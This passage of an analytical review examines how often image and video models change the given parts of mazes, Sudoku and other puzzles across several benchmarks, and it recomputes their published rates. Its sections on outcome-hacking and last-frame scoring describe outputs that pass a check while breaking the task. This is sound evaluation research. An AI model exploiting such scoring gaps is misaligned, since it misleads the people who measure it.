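A more serious problem is that the judge's scores for image models are inconsistent with each other. By those scores, GPT-image-1.5 changed 2.5 per cent of the hard depth-first mazes, crossed walls in 9.17 per cent and failed to reach the target in 13.33 per cent. These failures add up to 25 per cent, so at least 75 per cent of the pictures should have passed all three tests. Yet the overall score, which Cai and colleagues define as passing those three tests, was 3.33 per cent. Something else must have affected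 the overall score, perhaps whether the path matched the reference solution. Until that is explained, the judge's separate rates for image models, including those for GPT-4o above, deserve some suspicion.

The pixel program also has problems, which are clearest in its results for GPT-image-1.5. Taken literally, its rates mean that the model redrew nearly all the easy mazes (96.7 and 98.3 per cent), about half of the medium ones, and almost none of the hard ones. Cai and colleagues take the results on hard mazes as a sign that the newer model follows its input better, but that doesn't explain why it would fail to copy a 3×3 maze, which has far fewer walls.

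A simple shift would produce the opposite pattern, even though misalignment is the obvious explanation. In pictures of the same size, harder mazes have thinner walls, so the same shift reduces their overlap more. Qwen-Image's rates do rise with maze size, from 60 to 98.3 per cent, while the judge found changes in only a few per cent of cases. Resizing or a slight shift could therefore account for much of Qwen-Image's rate, though thin walls are also harder to copy.

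For GPT-image-1.5, a change to the outer wall would fit better. This is a conjecture, but it can be worked out. Suppose the walls are as thick as the corridors. In a maze of n×n cells with one route between any two cells, the walls then take up 2(n + 1)² squares, and 8n of those belong to the outer wall. If the model trims away half of the outer wall's area and copies everything else perfectly, the result is

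IoU = 1 − 2n/(n + 1)²

This is 0.63 for a 3×3 maze, 0.78 for 7×7, 0.80 for 8×8 (just above the threshold) and 0.87 for 13×13. The program would fail every easy maze and the smaller half of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which is close to the published pattern. The trimmed maze would still be the same problem, since a thinner outer wall closes it off just as well.

Half was chosen to fit the data, so other explanations remain possible, including that the model really did redraw small mazes. Looking at the pictures would settle which is right. Cai and colleagues tested their maze program against human labels for the three video models only, so its high agreement with those labels doesn't show that these rates are accurate.

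### Does crossing a wall change the maze?

For Veo 3, the judge found changes in at most 15.5 per cent of the videos in any set, while the pixel program found them in at least 71 per cent. Small shifts and resizing may partly explain the gap. The mean wall IoU was 0.66, about what a straight wall would score if it moved sideways by a fifth of its thickness. Resizing alone had lowered the wall IoU of one otherwise sound Veo 3 video to 0.80.

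Cai and colleagues blame wall crossings for most of the changes. The two failures occurred together in 84.99 per cent of Veo 3's videos. Of the videos with a changed layout, 93.92 per cent also had a crossing, and of those with a crossing, 94.18 per cent also had a changed layout. These percentages are enough to reconstruct the full breakdown:

| | Layout changed | Layout kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wall crossed | 85.0% | 5.3% |
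| No wall crossed | 5.5% | 4.3% |

Each failure occurred in about 90 per cent of videos, so the two would occur together in 81.7 per cent of videos even if they were unrelated. The observed rate was only slightly higher, at 85.0 per cent. The paper also reports a phi coefficient of 0.38, which is a moderate association (phi measures association between two yes-or-no variables, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match). The coefficient does not show which failure came first, and a missing wall could just as well lead to a crossing.

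Part of the association between wall crossings and layout changes comes from mixing easy mazes with harder ones. On the medium and hard mazes, every layout failed the check whether or not the marker crossed a wall, so those videos can't show that crossing made a difference. On the easy mazes, the published rates imply that the layout failed in roughly 79 per cent of videos with a crossing and 48 per cent of those without one. Crossings may well damage the maze, but the failures without a crossing show that something else is contributing, and resizing is a good candidate.

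### Other maze tests of the same models

Sora 2's results look quite different in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (Deng, 2025). It succeeded on 13 of 15 mazes (87 per cent), all 3×3. A success meant a score of at least 4 out of 5 on a scale used by both human raters and GPT-4o, which compared the video's last frame with the expected one.

Fifteen mazes is a small sample, and the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent, but chance doesn't explain the difference from MMGR. If Sora 2 had redrawn 67.5 per cent of the mazes and the raters had rejected those, the chance of 13 or more successes would be about 1 in 40,000. One possible reason for the difference is that Deng padded each picture with grey to fit the shape of the model's video, so Sora 2 didn't need to stretch the maze or invent something to put beside it. The mazes also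 looked different, with a green dot for the start and a red flag for the goal. And raters who looked mainly for the dot beside the flag may have overlooked changes to the walls.

Wan and colleagues found that Sora 2 reached the goal in 75 per cent of regular mazes but followed the shortest path exactly in only 1.4 per cent. They counted the goal as reached if the tracked object ended up in the goal region, whatever path it took. Neither figure measures how often the walls changed, although inconsistent layouts were among the failures they observed.

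A newer benchmark, *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, March 2026), does score preservation of the maze separately. It tests image models on mazes from 2×2 to 7×7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again the judge, checked whether each output kept the structure of the input, followed the rules and matched the correct solution.

| Model | Maze kept | Rules followed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 96% | 23% | 5% |
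| Nano Banana Pro | 93% | 50% | 11% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Nano Banana | 38% | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here too, a model could preserve nearly every maze and solve very few. But two of the rows contradict MMGR, which puts the two models in the opposite order. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI sells to developers, kept 96 per cent of the mazes here, whereas MMGR's judge found that GPT-4o kept between 5 and 40 per cent. Nano Banana kept 38 per cent here but at least 85 per cent in every MMGR set, according to either evaluator.

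They used the same judge model, so the difference must come from the mazes, the instructions, the service through which the models received them, or what the judge was asked. On a sample drawn from all of ViGoR-Bench's tasks, the judge agreed with people on 78.6 per cent of verdicts about final pictures. The judge could therefore make sizeable errors, but they are unlikely to explain a gap between 96 and 40 per cent. It seems safer to treat a redrawing rate as the result of a particular test than as a general property of a model.

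*SketchVLM* (April 2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro scored 93.3 per cent on a maze task but sometimes altered the entire image. The model was given a list of directions and had to draw the path and determine whether it reached the goal without crossing a wall. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. High scores on this task can be misleading because a model can get the yes-or-no answer right and still return a picture of a different maze. The paper does not report how often this happened.

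Zhao and colleagues report maze scores for image models from 2026, but not how often the models altered the mazes. GenPuzzle has 64 mazes at each of three levels, and each model produced one picture per maze.

| Level | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 33.33 | 29.68 | 29.68 |
| Intermediate | 31.77 | 31.77 | 30.21 |
| Advanced | 28.64 | 29.16 | 28.64 |

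A judge model gave each picture 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, which Zhao and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Serious damage to the original limited how many points a picture could get. A model would score 33.33 if all 64 pictures earned one point, but also if a third of them were perfect and the rest earned none, so the score isn't the share of mazes solved. The first case is more likely because scores vary little between levels or between models, so most pictures probably got partial credit and few were right. The totals also don't show whether a picture lost points for redrawing the maze or for running through a wall.

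## How often do they change the given parts of other puzzles?

Outside mazes, the most detailed rates of changed parts are for Sudoku. All three video models that Cai and colleagues tested changed clues in most videos, while the image models ranged from changing no clues to changing clues in every large grid. For matchstick puzzles, jigsaws and sliding tiles, benchmarks mostly report overall scores and examples rather than how often models change the given parts.

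### Sudoku clues

MMGR has 300 Sudokus, with 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles in each of two sizes, 4×4 and 9×9. Harder puzzles have fewer clues. MMGR tests the same eight models on these as on the mazes. The table gives the share of outputs in which the digit-reading program found at least one changed clue, with a range where the share varied between sets.

| Model | Outputs with a changed clue |
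|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 100% |
| Wan 2.2 | 100% |
| Veo 3 | 80–91% |
| Qwen-Image | 91–97% |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 60–81% for 4×4, 100% for 9×9 |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| Nano Banana | 0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives Veo 3's range as 85 to 91 per cent. A video counts as changed if any frame has a changed clue. The judge model's rates for the video models were also high, from 66 to 100 per cent, so the rates for video are high whichever evaluator is right.

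How often a model changes mazes is a poor predictor of how often it changes Sudoku clues. By the programs' counts, GPT-4o changed every maze but no Sudoku clues, while GPT-image-1.5 changed almost none of the hard mazes but changed clues in every 9×9 Sudoku.

The video models mostly spoiled the Sudokus without solving a substitute. A solved substitute would have no repeated digits in any row, column or box. In the 4×4 videos, the share of rows, columns and boxes with a repeat averaged 62.5 per cent for Sora 2, 85.7 per cent for Veo 3 and 93.2 per cent for Wan 2.2. If every cell held a random digit from 1 to 4, the expected share would be

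1 − 4!/4⁴ ≈ 91%

so Veo 3 and Wan 2.2 did about as well as random digits. Veo 3 filled 26.7 per cent of the blanks correctly, and guessing would get 25 per cent. In 16.8 per cent of its 4×4 videos it wrote digits that a 4×4 Sudoku doesn't use at all.

GPT-image-1.5 changed clues in about 63 per cent of the easy 4×4 grids but solved 22.67 per cent of all the easy grids. Cai and colleagues call this paradoxical and suggest that the model may be reinterpreting the puzzle. But a grid with a changed clue scores 0, so every success came from the 37 per cent of grids with unchanged clues, and the model solved about 61 per cent of those. Nano Banana kept all its clues and solved only 32.8 per cent of the easy grids. Unless the grids with unchanged clues happened to be easier, changing clues lowered GPT-image-1.5's score more than its mistakes in solving Sudoku did.

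### Did Nano Banana Pro change the clues?

The judge model found changed clues in 35 per cent of Nano Banana Pro's easy 4×4 grids, but the digit-reading program found none. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the true rate were 35 per cent, the probability of 50 puzzles without a changed clue would be about 1 in 2 billion.

The judge's verdicts are doubtful because it received the model's picture and the solved grid, but not the original puzzle. Unless the solved grid marked the clues in some way, the judge could not distinguish a changed clue from a blank filled in wrongly.

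Its figures are also inconsistent. According to the judge, Nano Banana Pro filled 97 per cent of the blanks correctly on these puzzles, yet solved none of them. A 4×4 Sudoku needs at least 4 clues to have a single solution, so it has at most 12 blanks, and a picture with any mistake has at least 1/12 of its blanks wrong. With 3 per cent of blanks wrong on average, at most 0.03 × 12 = 36 per cent of the pictures could contain a mistake, so at least 64 per cent had every blank right. Since 65 per cent had unchanged clues, at least 29 per cent must have had unchanged clues and every blank right, which means they were solved. Cai and colleagues attribute the score of 0 to changed clues, but only 35 per cent of the pictures had them.

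The program's finding that three image models changed no clues has weaknesses too. Cai and colleagues compared the program with human labels only for the video models. The zero is also surprising, because a program that read 99.9 per cent of digits correctly would wrongly report a changed clue in about 3 per cent of flawless 9×9 grids with 30 clues. Perhaps the program read the clues more accurately than that, or perhaps it ignored clues it couldn't read, in which case it would also miss any that the model had erased.

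Its results for Qwen-Image look worse. On the 9×9 grids, Qwen-Image got 0.1 per cent of the blanks right according to the program and 72 to 74 per cent according to the judge. Random digits would get 11 per cent, so the program's score suggests that many cells were blank or that the program failed to read them.

Misalignment could cause such failures, because the program cuts each picture into equal cells. If the model shifts the grid by 6 per cent of its width, the digits move by more than half a cell in a 9×9 grid but less than a quarter of a cell in a 4×4 grid. A shift might also explain some of GPT-image-1.5's 100 per cent on the larger grids.

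For Nano Banana Pro, the program's figure is still the better supported of the two, because the program at least had the original clues to compare. Someone could settle the question by comparing the 50 puzzles with the pictures made from them.

### Newer models on GenPuzzle

GenPuzzle tests newer image models on a wider range of puzzles. Zhao and colleagues gave 2,005 problems in 12 tracks to Seedream 5.0 Pro (from ByteDance), Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2. The overall scores, out of 100, were 40.57, 32.37 and 29.41. Every track has equal weight, so the 78 Sudokus count for as much as the 394 pattern puzzles. These are the nine tracks other than mazes:

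| Track | Problems | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana 2.0 | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4×4) | 78 | 96.15 | 72.22 | 60.26 |
| Board games | 300 | 66.69 | 44.60 | 42.03 |
| Views of a 3D object | 90 | 53.09 | 49.04 | 50.51 |
| Nonograms | 150 | 49.78 | 36.89 | 29.11 |
| Tangrams | 150 | 45.78 | 16.22 | 17.55 |
| Proofs drawn as diagrams | 295 | 38.01 | 38.74 | 35.74 |
| Pattern completion | 394 | 30.89 | 19.80 | 15.14 |
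| Matchsticks | 300 | 10.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Spatial construction | 56 | 2.07 | 17.26 | 13.69 |

In a nonogram, numbers beside the grid show how many cells to fill in each row and column. In a tangram, the solver makes a shape from a fixed set of pieces.

Zhao and colleagues require an output to preserve the original, but they don't report how often outputs failed to do so. Readers can't calculate those rates from the scores, because the scores combine preservation with other criteria. In board games, for example, preserving the input is worth 20 points, the layout 15 and the logic of the move 45. A model that makes the right move but redraws a few unrelated pieces could still score well.

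The Sudoku scores do allow a rough limit on how many grids Seedream 5.0 Pro could have returned with a changed clue. Nano Banana 2.0's score of 72.22 would correspond to 56.33 solved grids out of 78, so some grids must have earned partial credit. All three scores fit a scale on which each grid earns 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If that was the scale, Seedream 5.0 Pro lost only nine thirds, so at least 69 of its 78 grids were perfect and at most 9 could have had a changed clue.

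This is probably real progress on small Sudokus. In MMGR, the best result on any 4×4 set was Nano Banana's 32.8 per cent, while Seedream 5.0 Pro's share of perfect grids would be at least 88 per cent. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks use different puzzles and have no models in common. The scores for Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2 can't be compared with MMGR's success rates in the same way, because they may include a lot of partial credit.

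The scores also don't show that these models can solve a 9×9 Sudoku, which GenPuzzle doesn't include, or that they now reliably preserve the original puzzle in general. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored only 10.67 on matchsticks, where the digits are just as simple but the model has to edit them stroke by stroke.

### True equations with the wrong sticks

Each matchstick problem scores 100 or 0, so the scores can be converted into counts. Out of 300 problems, Seedream 5.0 Pro solved 32, Nano Banana 2.0 solved 9 and GPT Image 2 solved 1. Besides the true equations with the wrong number of sticks, Zhao and colleagues often found plausible edits that moved the wrong number of sticks. They don't say what share of the failures each kind made up.

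A stick puzzle might show the false equation 5 + 3 = 6, which the solver must make true by moving one stick. With calculator-style digits, a 3 or a 5 takes five sticks, a 9 takes six, and an 8 takes seven. A minus sign takes one.

| Equation | Sticks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 6 = 20 | The original |
| 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 6 = 20 | One stick moved within the first digit |
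| 9 − 3 = 6 | 6 + 1 + 5 + 2 + 6 = 20 | One stick moved from the plus sign to the first digit |
| 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 21 | One stick added to the last digit |

The second and third rows are both correct answers, so an evaluator who accepted only a picture matching one reference solution would reject the other. The last row is the altered input. It differs from the original by a single stroke, whereas each correct answer removes a stroke in one place and draws it in another. Its equation is true, so anyone checking only the arithmetic would accept it.

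### Painting the finished picture

In a jigsaw, the pieces may move but what is printed on them must stay the same. An image model can break this rule by recognizing the subject and painting a new picture of it. In GIR-Bench, Li and colleagues cut photographs into square tiles, shuffled them so that at least half were out of place, and asked models to restore the photographs. The photographs showed animals, plants and places, which an image model can paint without using the tiles.

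GPT-Image-1 scored highest, at 0.406 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) at 0.382. Li and colleagues describe the results as "globally coherent yet unfaithful reconstructions", which is what repainting would produce. But they don't report how often the models repaint, and that rate can't be calculated from the score, which is based on the Fréchet Inception Distance. This metric compares the statistics of image features in two collections of pictures, so a newly painted lion may have much the same features as the photographed lion even if none of the original tiles remain.

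A program could separate repainting from a bad arrangement by cutting the output into tiles and looking for a rearrangement π such that

output tile j = input tile π(j)

for every j, within a small tolerance, with each input tile used exactly once. If a rearrangement exists but puts tiles in the wrong places, the model has made a plain error. If none exists, the model has changed the pieces.

Sliding puzzles make it even easier to draw the answer without working it out. The usual 3×3 version has eight numbered tiles and a gap, and the aim is to slide the tiles into order. All 9!/2 = 181,440 solvable starting positions have the same final picture, so a model can draw a correct final board without looking at the one it was given. Only the moves can show whether it solved the puzzle.

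Some boards can't be solved at all, such as this one:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | _ |

Every move swaps the gap with a neighbouring tile, and the gap needs an even number of moves to return to its corner. Exchanging only the 7 and the 8 takes an odd number of swaps, so no series of legal moves can do it. A model that returned this board in the right order would have had to renumber the tiles or make an illegal move.

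Researchers have addressed this in the instructions as well as in the scoring. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) prompts a video model not to let tiles "change, swap, or lose their numbers at any point". *Uni-MMMU* (2025) draws the eight tiles and the gap as solid blocks in nine fixed colours, so a program can identify each one in a model's pictures.

*Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that reads the board from the frames of a video and selects the best legal sequence of positions from the start. To succeed, a video must reach the goal with the same set of tiles and no illegal moves. But a video can pass even if the program can't read the board in almost 80 per cent of the frames, and a tile could change its number unnoticed in one of those.

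ViGoR-Bench includes jigsaws and Klotski, a puzzle in which blocks of different sizes slide around a tray. For Klotski, Han and colleagues had people solve real puzzles and photographed the solutions. They found that the models' success on jigsaws fell sharply as the number of pieces grew. They chart the results for each kind of puzzle but list exact preservation scores only for mazes and for all 918 problems together.

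### Scores that cover many tasks

ViGoR-Bench's combined figures are the closest to a general preservation rate. A judge model decided whether each final picture or last video frame kept the main structure of the original.

| Model | Structure kept | Task solved |
|---|---|---|
| DiMOO | 73.3% | 1.4% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-image-1 | 57.5% | 13.4% |
| Nano Banana | 57.0% | 16.3% |
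| Veo 3 | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 24.5% | 10.1% |

As in the Sudoku test, the two video models did worse than the leading image models. But the problems range from algebra to sorting rubbish, so Nano Banana Pro's preservation score of 70.2 per cent doesn't mean that it altered 29.8 per cent of its puzzles. Preservation alone is a poor way to rank models, because DiMOO, an open model, kept the most and solved almost nothing, and a program that returned every picture untouched would have kept everything.

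Han and colleagues also had a language model split each task into a series of smaller edits. GPT-image-1 then kept the structure in only 27.8 per cent of cases. Nano Banana Pro's rate fell slightly, to 66.3 per cent, while Nano Banana's rose to 63.8 per cent. Each extra edit copies the picture again, which gives the model another chance to change something, but smaller steps can also help, as they did for Nano Banana.

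Some problems require only a mark on top of the original image. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes 280 such questions, called BabyVision-Gen, which ask models to circle the odd one out, trace a line or mark the matching shape. The instructions call for minimal marks on the original image. Nano Banana Pro answered 18.3 per cent correctly, GPT-Image-1.5 9.8 per cent and Qwen-Image-Edit 4.8 per cent, and none of them solved any of the mazes.

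These are accuracy figures, and BabyVision-Gen has no separate score for alterations. Its judge model is given the original picture, a reference solution and the output, and checks whether the mark on the output matches the reference. The judge agreed with people on 269 of 280 pictures by Nano Banana Pro (96 per cent), compared with the roughly 80 per cent it could get by failing every picture. But both were assessing the answer, so either might pass a correct circle on a slightly redrawn picture.

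Redrawing the picture matters most in odd-one-out questions, where Nano Banana Pro had its best result, 35.4 per cent. The answer to these questions is a small visual difference, and a model that redraws the picture can erase that difference or add a new one, as ChatGPT did with the raccoon.

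## What can a correct last frame hide in a video?

A correct last frame can hide anything the model changed and then put back, such as a Sudoku clue that turned into another digit for a second. If the evaluator checks only the part of the frame that holds the answer, changes that remain in the last frame can also go unnoticed. In one small test built to expose the problem, more than half of the videos with a correct ending contained errors earlier.

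The case for solving problems with video rests on the chain-of-frames idea, in which successive frames serve as steps of reasoning. In a sliding puzzle, the first frame shows the original, later frames show the tiles moving one at a time, and the last frame shows the result. A viewer can go back and check each move. This only works if the problem stays the same throughout. Let g(f) stand for the given elements as they appear in frame f. A video with frames f₁ to fₙ leaves the original I alone if

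g(fₖ) = g(I) for every k from 1 to n

If an evaluator compares only the last frame with the original, they test this only for k = n and leave the other 191 frames of a Veo 3 video unchecked.

For some tasks, the last frame is nearly useless for checking a video. One task in VIPER, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, asks for a slow zoom into a picture and back out, with nothing in the picture changing. The last frame should look just like the original. A video that never zoomed would pass a last-frame check, and so would one in which half the objects changed during the zoom and then changed back.

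### VIPER

Before building the full benchmark, Li and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from existing benchmarks. They chose tasks in which the process matters to the answer, such as solving maths problems and tracing a trajectory. Each model made one video per task, and the researchers scored each video first by its last frame and then as a whole.

| Model | Last frame correct | Whole video correct | Difference |
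|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 66% | 30% | 36 points |
| Sora 2 | 70% | 24% | 46 points |

Veo 3.1 went from 33 correct videos to 15, and Sora 2 from 35 to 12. Their ranking reverses, but gaps of only two or three videos mean little. The tasks were chosen to expose bad processes, so these rates shouldn't be applied to video models' answers in general.

The main benchmark has 309 items in 16 tasks, including mazes, Sudoku, chess, rolling dice and moving objects with a robot arm. A judge model, GPT-5, looks at frames sampled from the video at a rate of r per second. If V̂ᵣ is the set of sampled frames, t the target of the task and c its constraints, the metric is

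OC@r = 1 if some frame in V̂ᵣ satisfies t, otherwise 0

PC@r = 1 if every frame in V̂ᵣ satisfies c, otherwise 0

POC@r = OC@r ∧ PC@r

OC stands for outcome consistency, PC for process consistency and POC for process-outcome consistency. A video passes only if it reaches the goal and breaks no constraint in any sampled frame. With task-specific instructions, the judge's verdicts generally matched those of human experts more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent without the instructions.

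The goal has to hold in only one sampled frame, which need not be the last. Video models usually produce clips of a fixed length, but a chess move may take only a second or two, and Li and colleagues found that models often keep changing the picture after finishing the task. If those later changes break a constraint, the video counts as outcome-hacking, even though the model may have solved the problem properly first. So the outcome-hacking rate in the main results isn't exactly the share of videos with a correct last frame and an invalid process.

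The main results use one frame per second:

| Model | Goal reached (OC) | Outcome-hacking | Goal and process valid (POC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.7% | 23.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 41.1% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 27.5% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6% | 27.9% | 7.7% |

The outcome-hacking rate is the first column minus the last. (The row for Wan 2.2 must contain a misprint, since a model can't reach the goal by an invalid process more often than it reaches the goal at all.) Veo 3.1 reached the goal most often, but nearly two thirds of those videos broke a constraint, as did about half of the Sora 2 videos that reached the goal.

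Outcome-hacking also includes videos where a marker takes a wrong path but still reaches the target, or a proof has an invalid step but the right answer, so these rates don't measure how often models altered their inputs. Li and colleagues describe unnecessary edits to the image as one of several failure patterns, but they don't report how often each occurred. The rate of altered inputs could also be higher than the outcome-hacking rate, because a video that changes the maze and never reaches the target doesn't count as outcome-hacking.

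In MMGR, Cai and colleagues found that Veo 3 reached the right final answer in 74 per cent of its videos on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but showed valid working in only 12 per cent. The working in a video can be wrong even when the problem is left unchanged. Some of the answers may have come from the language model that rewrites the user's instruction, which would explain how they could appear without working to support them.

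### How many frames to look at

Li and colleagues also varied the sampling rate. The table gives the percentages of videos that reached the goal, that had a valid process, and that met both conditions.

| Frames per second | Veo 3.1: goal / process / both | Sora 2: goal / process / both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.5 / 33.7 / 28.2 | 47.1 / 35.4 / 28.0 |
| 1 | 59.7 / 21.8 / 20.3 | 51.8 / 31.0 / 23.3 |
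| 2 | 58.9 / 16.5 / 15.4 | 48.5 / 32.0 / 21.9 |

Veo 3.1's score fell from 28.2 to 15.4, so almost half of its apparent successes disappeared when the judge saw more of each video. If a violation lasts d seconds and the sampling starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is

min(1, r × d)

For a half-second violation, that is 25 per cent at the lowest rate, 50 per cent at the middle rate and 100 per cent at the highest.

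Some of the movement in the table is noise. If the denser samples include all the frames in the sparser ones, adding frames can only raise the share of videos that reach the goal and lower the share with a valid process. Yet Veo 3.1's goal rate fell, and Sora 2's process rate rose by a point between one and two frames per second. The judge's verdicts evidently vary by a few points, so Sora 2's drop from 23.3 to 21.9 may be noise. The halving of Veo 3.1's process rate is much too large for that. The rate was still falling at two frames per second, so a program that checked every frame would probably pass fewer than 15.4 per cent of its videos.

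### Clues, examples and staircases

The given elements of a problem often change partway through a video. Cai and colleagues describe this in Veo 3's Sudoku videos, where early frames often respect the clues and later frames change more and more of them. In one easy 4×4 puzzle, the model replaced a correct 2 in the top-left cell with a 3 after two seconds. A second later, it changed a 4 in another cell to a 2, which happened to remove a conflict.

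An average 4×4 video had 34.5 affected frames, which contained 91.3 changed clues in total, or between two and three per frame. One clue was wrong for 28 frames in a row, a little over a second. But on average, about 82 per cent of the frames in a video had every clue right, so an evaluator who checked one random frame would usually have missed the changes.

If changes build up over time, the last frame is a better choice than a random one. A last-frame comparison is then more likely to catch drift than other alterations, provided the evaluator checks the clues and not only the answer. The averages don't show when in the video the changes occurred, so we can't tell from them how much a last-frame comparison would have missed.

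In ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, the drift affects the before-and-after examples that show the solver what to do with the test grid. Cai and colleagues show two Veo 3 videos in which the examples change colour and pattern while the model works on the test grid. In one, the contents of example grids disappear entirely.

Suppose the examples in a puzzle show red cells turning blue, but those blue cells drift to green by the last frame of the video. The correct answer to the puzzle shown in that frame is green. A model that filled the test grid in blue would have solved the original puzzle, but its answer would look wrong beside the changed examples. Here S is valid for P but not for P′, which is the reverse of the usual case.

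That answer would count as correct under MMGR's ARC score. The score requires the generated solution to match the correct grid exactly, and its criteria don't mention whether the examples were preserved. Veo 3 passed a supporting measure called grid integrity in 32.98 per cent of cases on the older ARC puzzles and 31.11 per cent on the newer ones. But that measure is defined by the size and layout of the output grid, so these figures don't show how often the examples were preserved.

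The navigation tasks do measure whether a video model preserves the scene. A figure has to move through a scanned home to a target that is either marked in red or described in words. Cai and colleagues were concerned that a model could "cheat" by painting a new target beneath the figure or changing the building, so they had the judge check separately whether the target kept its size, position and appearance, and whether the rest of the scene stayed the same.

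One task shows the home as a cutaway, like a doll's house. In one video, Veo 3 brought the figure to the target, but it replaced a curved staircase with a straight one and had the figure jump from the second floor to the ground floor. If the straight staircase was still there at the end, comparing the last frame with the original would reveal that change but not the jump. Given the same scene, Sora 2 drew a new building in a different style and moved the red marker from the floor to a wall. Wan 2.2 kept the building but shifted a table from one side to the other within the first second.

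On the simpler versions of this task, the video models brought the figure to the target with success rates of 85 to 89 per cent. The rates were far lower when the target and scene also had to stay unchanged. Veo 3 managed this in 11.67 per cent of videos of single-floor homes, and Sora 2 scored zero in almost every category. In one comparison, the scene stayed consistent in 44.44 per cent of Sora 2's videos and 15 per cent of Veo 3's. Veo 3's rate fell to 5 per cent when the target was described in words. The image model Nano Banana kept the scene consistent in 86 to 100 per cent of its pictures, but a single picture has no later frames in which the scene could change.

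These figures need care because they come from detailed runs that put Veo 3's overall success on the task at 0 to 3 per cent, while MMGR's headline table puts it at 22.5 per cent. The judge was also lenient in the other navigation tasks. For short walks to a visible target, it passed 73.33 per cent of Veo 3's videos, while people passed 25 per cent. For routes seen from above, it passed 37.14 per cent and people passed 10.34 per cent. If it was equally lenient about the doll's houses, even 15 per cent is too high. Cai and colleagues report that Veo 3 kept scenes much more consistent when it had to draw the route on a floor plan at the same time, so the rate depends on the task as well as the model.

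### Can the choice of task solve the problem?

The benchmark *V-ReasonBench* scores only the last frame, on the grounds that it contains the model's answer and that checking every step is expensive and unreliable. In early trials, its designers saw a mouse reach the cheese in a maze after passing through solid walls, and a Newton's cradle (a desk toy with a row of swinging balls) end in the right position although the balls had not passed on the motion. They therefore preferred tasks where "any process error necessarily yields an incorrect terminal state", and the final set of 13 tasks has no mazes.

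A correct last frame never guarantees that the earlier frames were correct. When a person solves a Sudoku in ink, an early mistake stays on the page. A video generator can change a clue in the fiftieth frame and restore it in the eightieth, because nothing forces each frame to follow from the previous one by a legal step. This may not matter to a user who wants a completed Sudoku, since the final grid has the original clues in place. Scoring only the last frame can therefore be defended for Sudoku, but not for mazes, where the route is the answer.

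*V-ReasonBench* may catch changes that are still present in the last frame, depending on how much of the frame each check covers.

| Task | What the check covers | Does it catch a changed given element? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Every digit in the grid | Yes |
| Tic-tac-toe | Every cell of the board | Yes |
| Code execution | The printed code and its output | Yes |
| Rule following | The grid to be filled in | No |
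| Visual analogy | The place where the missing object belongs | Probably not |
| Sequence completion | The missing panels | Probably not |

The first three checks work as intended if the judge reads the symbols correctly. Seedance 1.0 Lite, for example, failed after turning a plain tic-tac-toe board into a chessboard with chess pieces in several cells. In the last three tasks, the instructions tell the model not to change the given grids or objects, but the score doesn't depend on whether it complies.

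The automatic verdicts matched human verdicts 97.09 per cent of the time. This agreement can't show that last-frame scoring is safe, because the people also judged whether the final frame solved the task.

Changes hidden by a correct last frame can't explain the whole difference between Sora 2's Sudoku scores in *V-ReasonBench* and MMGR. The model solved half the Sudokus in *V-ReasonBench*, where one correct last frame in five attempts is enough, and none in MMGR, where a changed clue in any frame means failure. If every attempt in *V-ReasonBench* had the same chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5 and p is about 13 per cent. But in MMGR even Sora 2's last frames were bad, with only 22.1 per cent of the blanks in 4×4 grids filled correctly, so the puzzles, the instructions or the reading of the digits must also have played a part.

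### Newer models on VGI-Bench

VGI-Bench, published by He and colleagues in August 2026, takes the opposite approach. It includes only tasks in which the process matters and scores the whole video. It has 27 tasks and 810 problems, mostly in realistic scenes, and each model attempted half of them. The main score gives partial credit, while strict success requires a completed task with no broken rules.

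| Model | Score out of 100 | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Gen-4.5 | 36.6 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.7 | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 19.1 | 1.0% |

People solved 97.1 per cent of the problems, but they only had to mark or describe a solution, not produce a video. The models' scores partly reflect how He and colleagues chose the tasks, since they accepted a task only if at least one model could solve an easy version and at least one failed.

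Video models have made some progress. Sora 2 was tested in both VIPER and VGI-Bench, which allows a rough comparison between the two. Seedance 1.5 pro passed less than half as many videos as Sora 2 in VIPER, while Seedance 2.0 had more than twice Sora 2's strict success rate in VGI-Bench.

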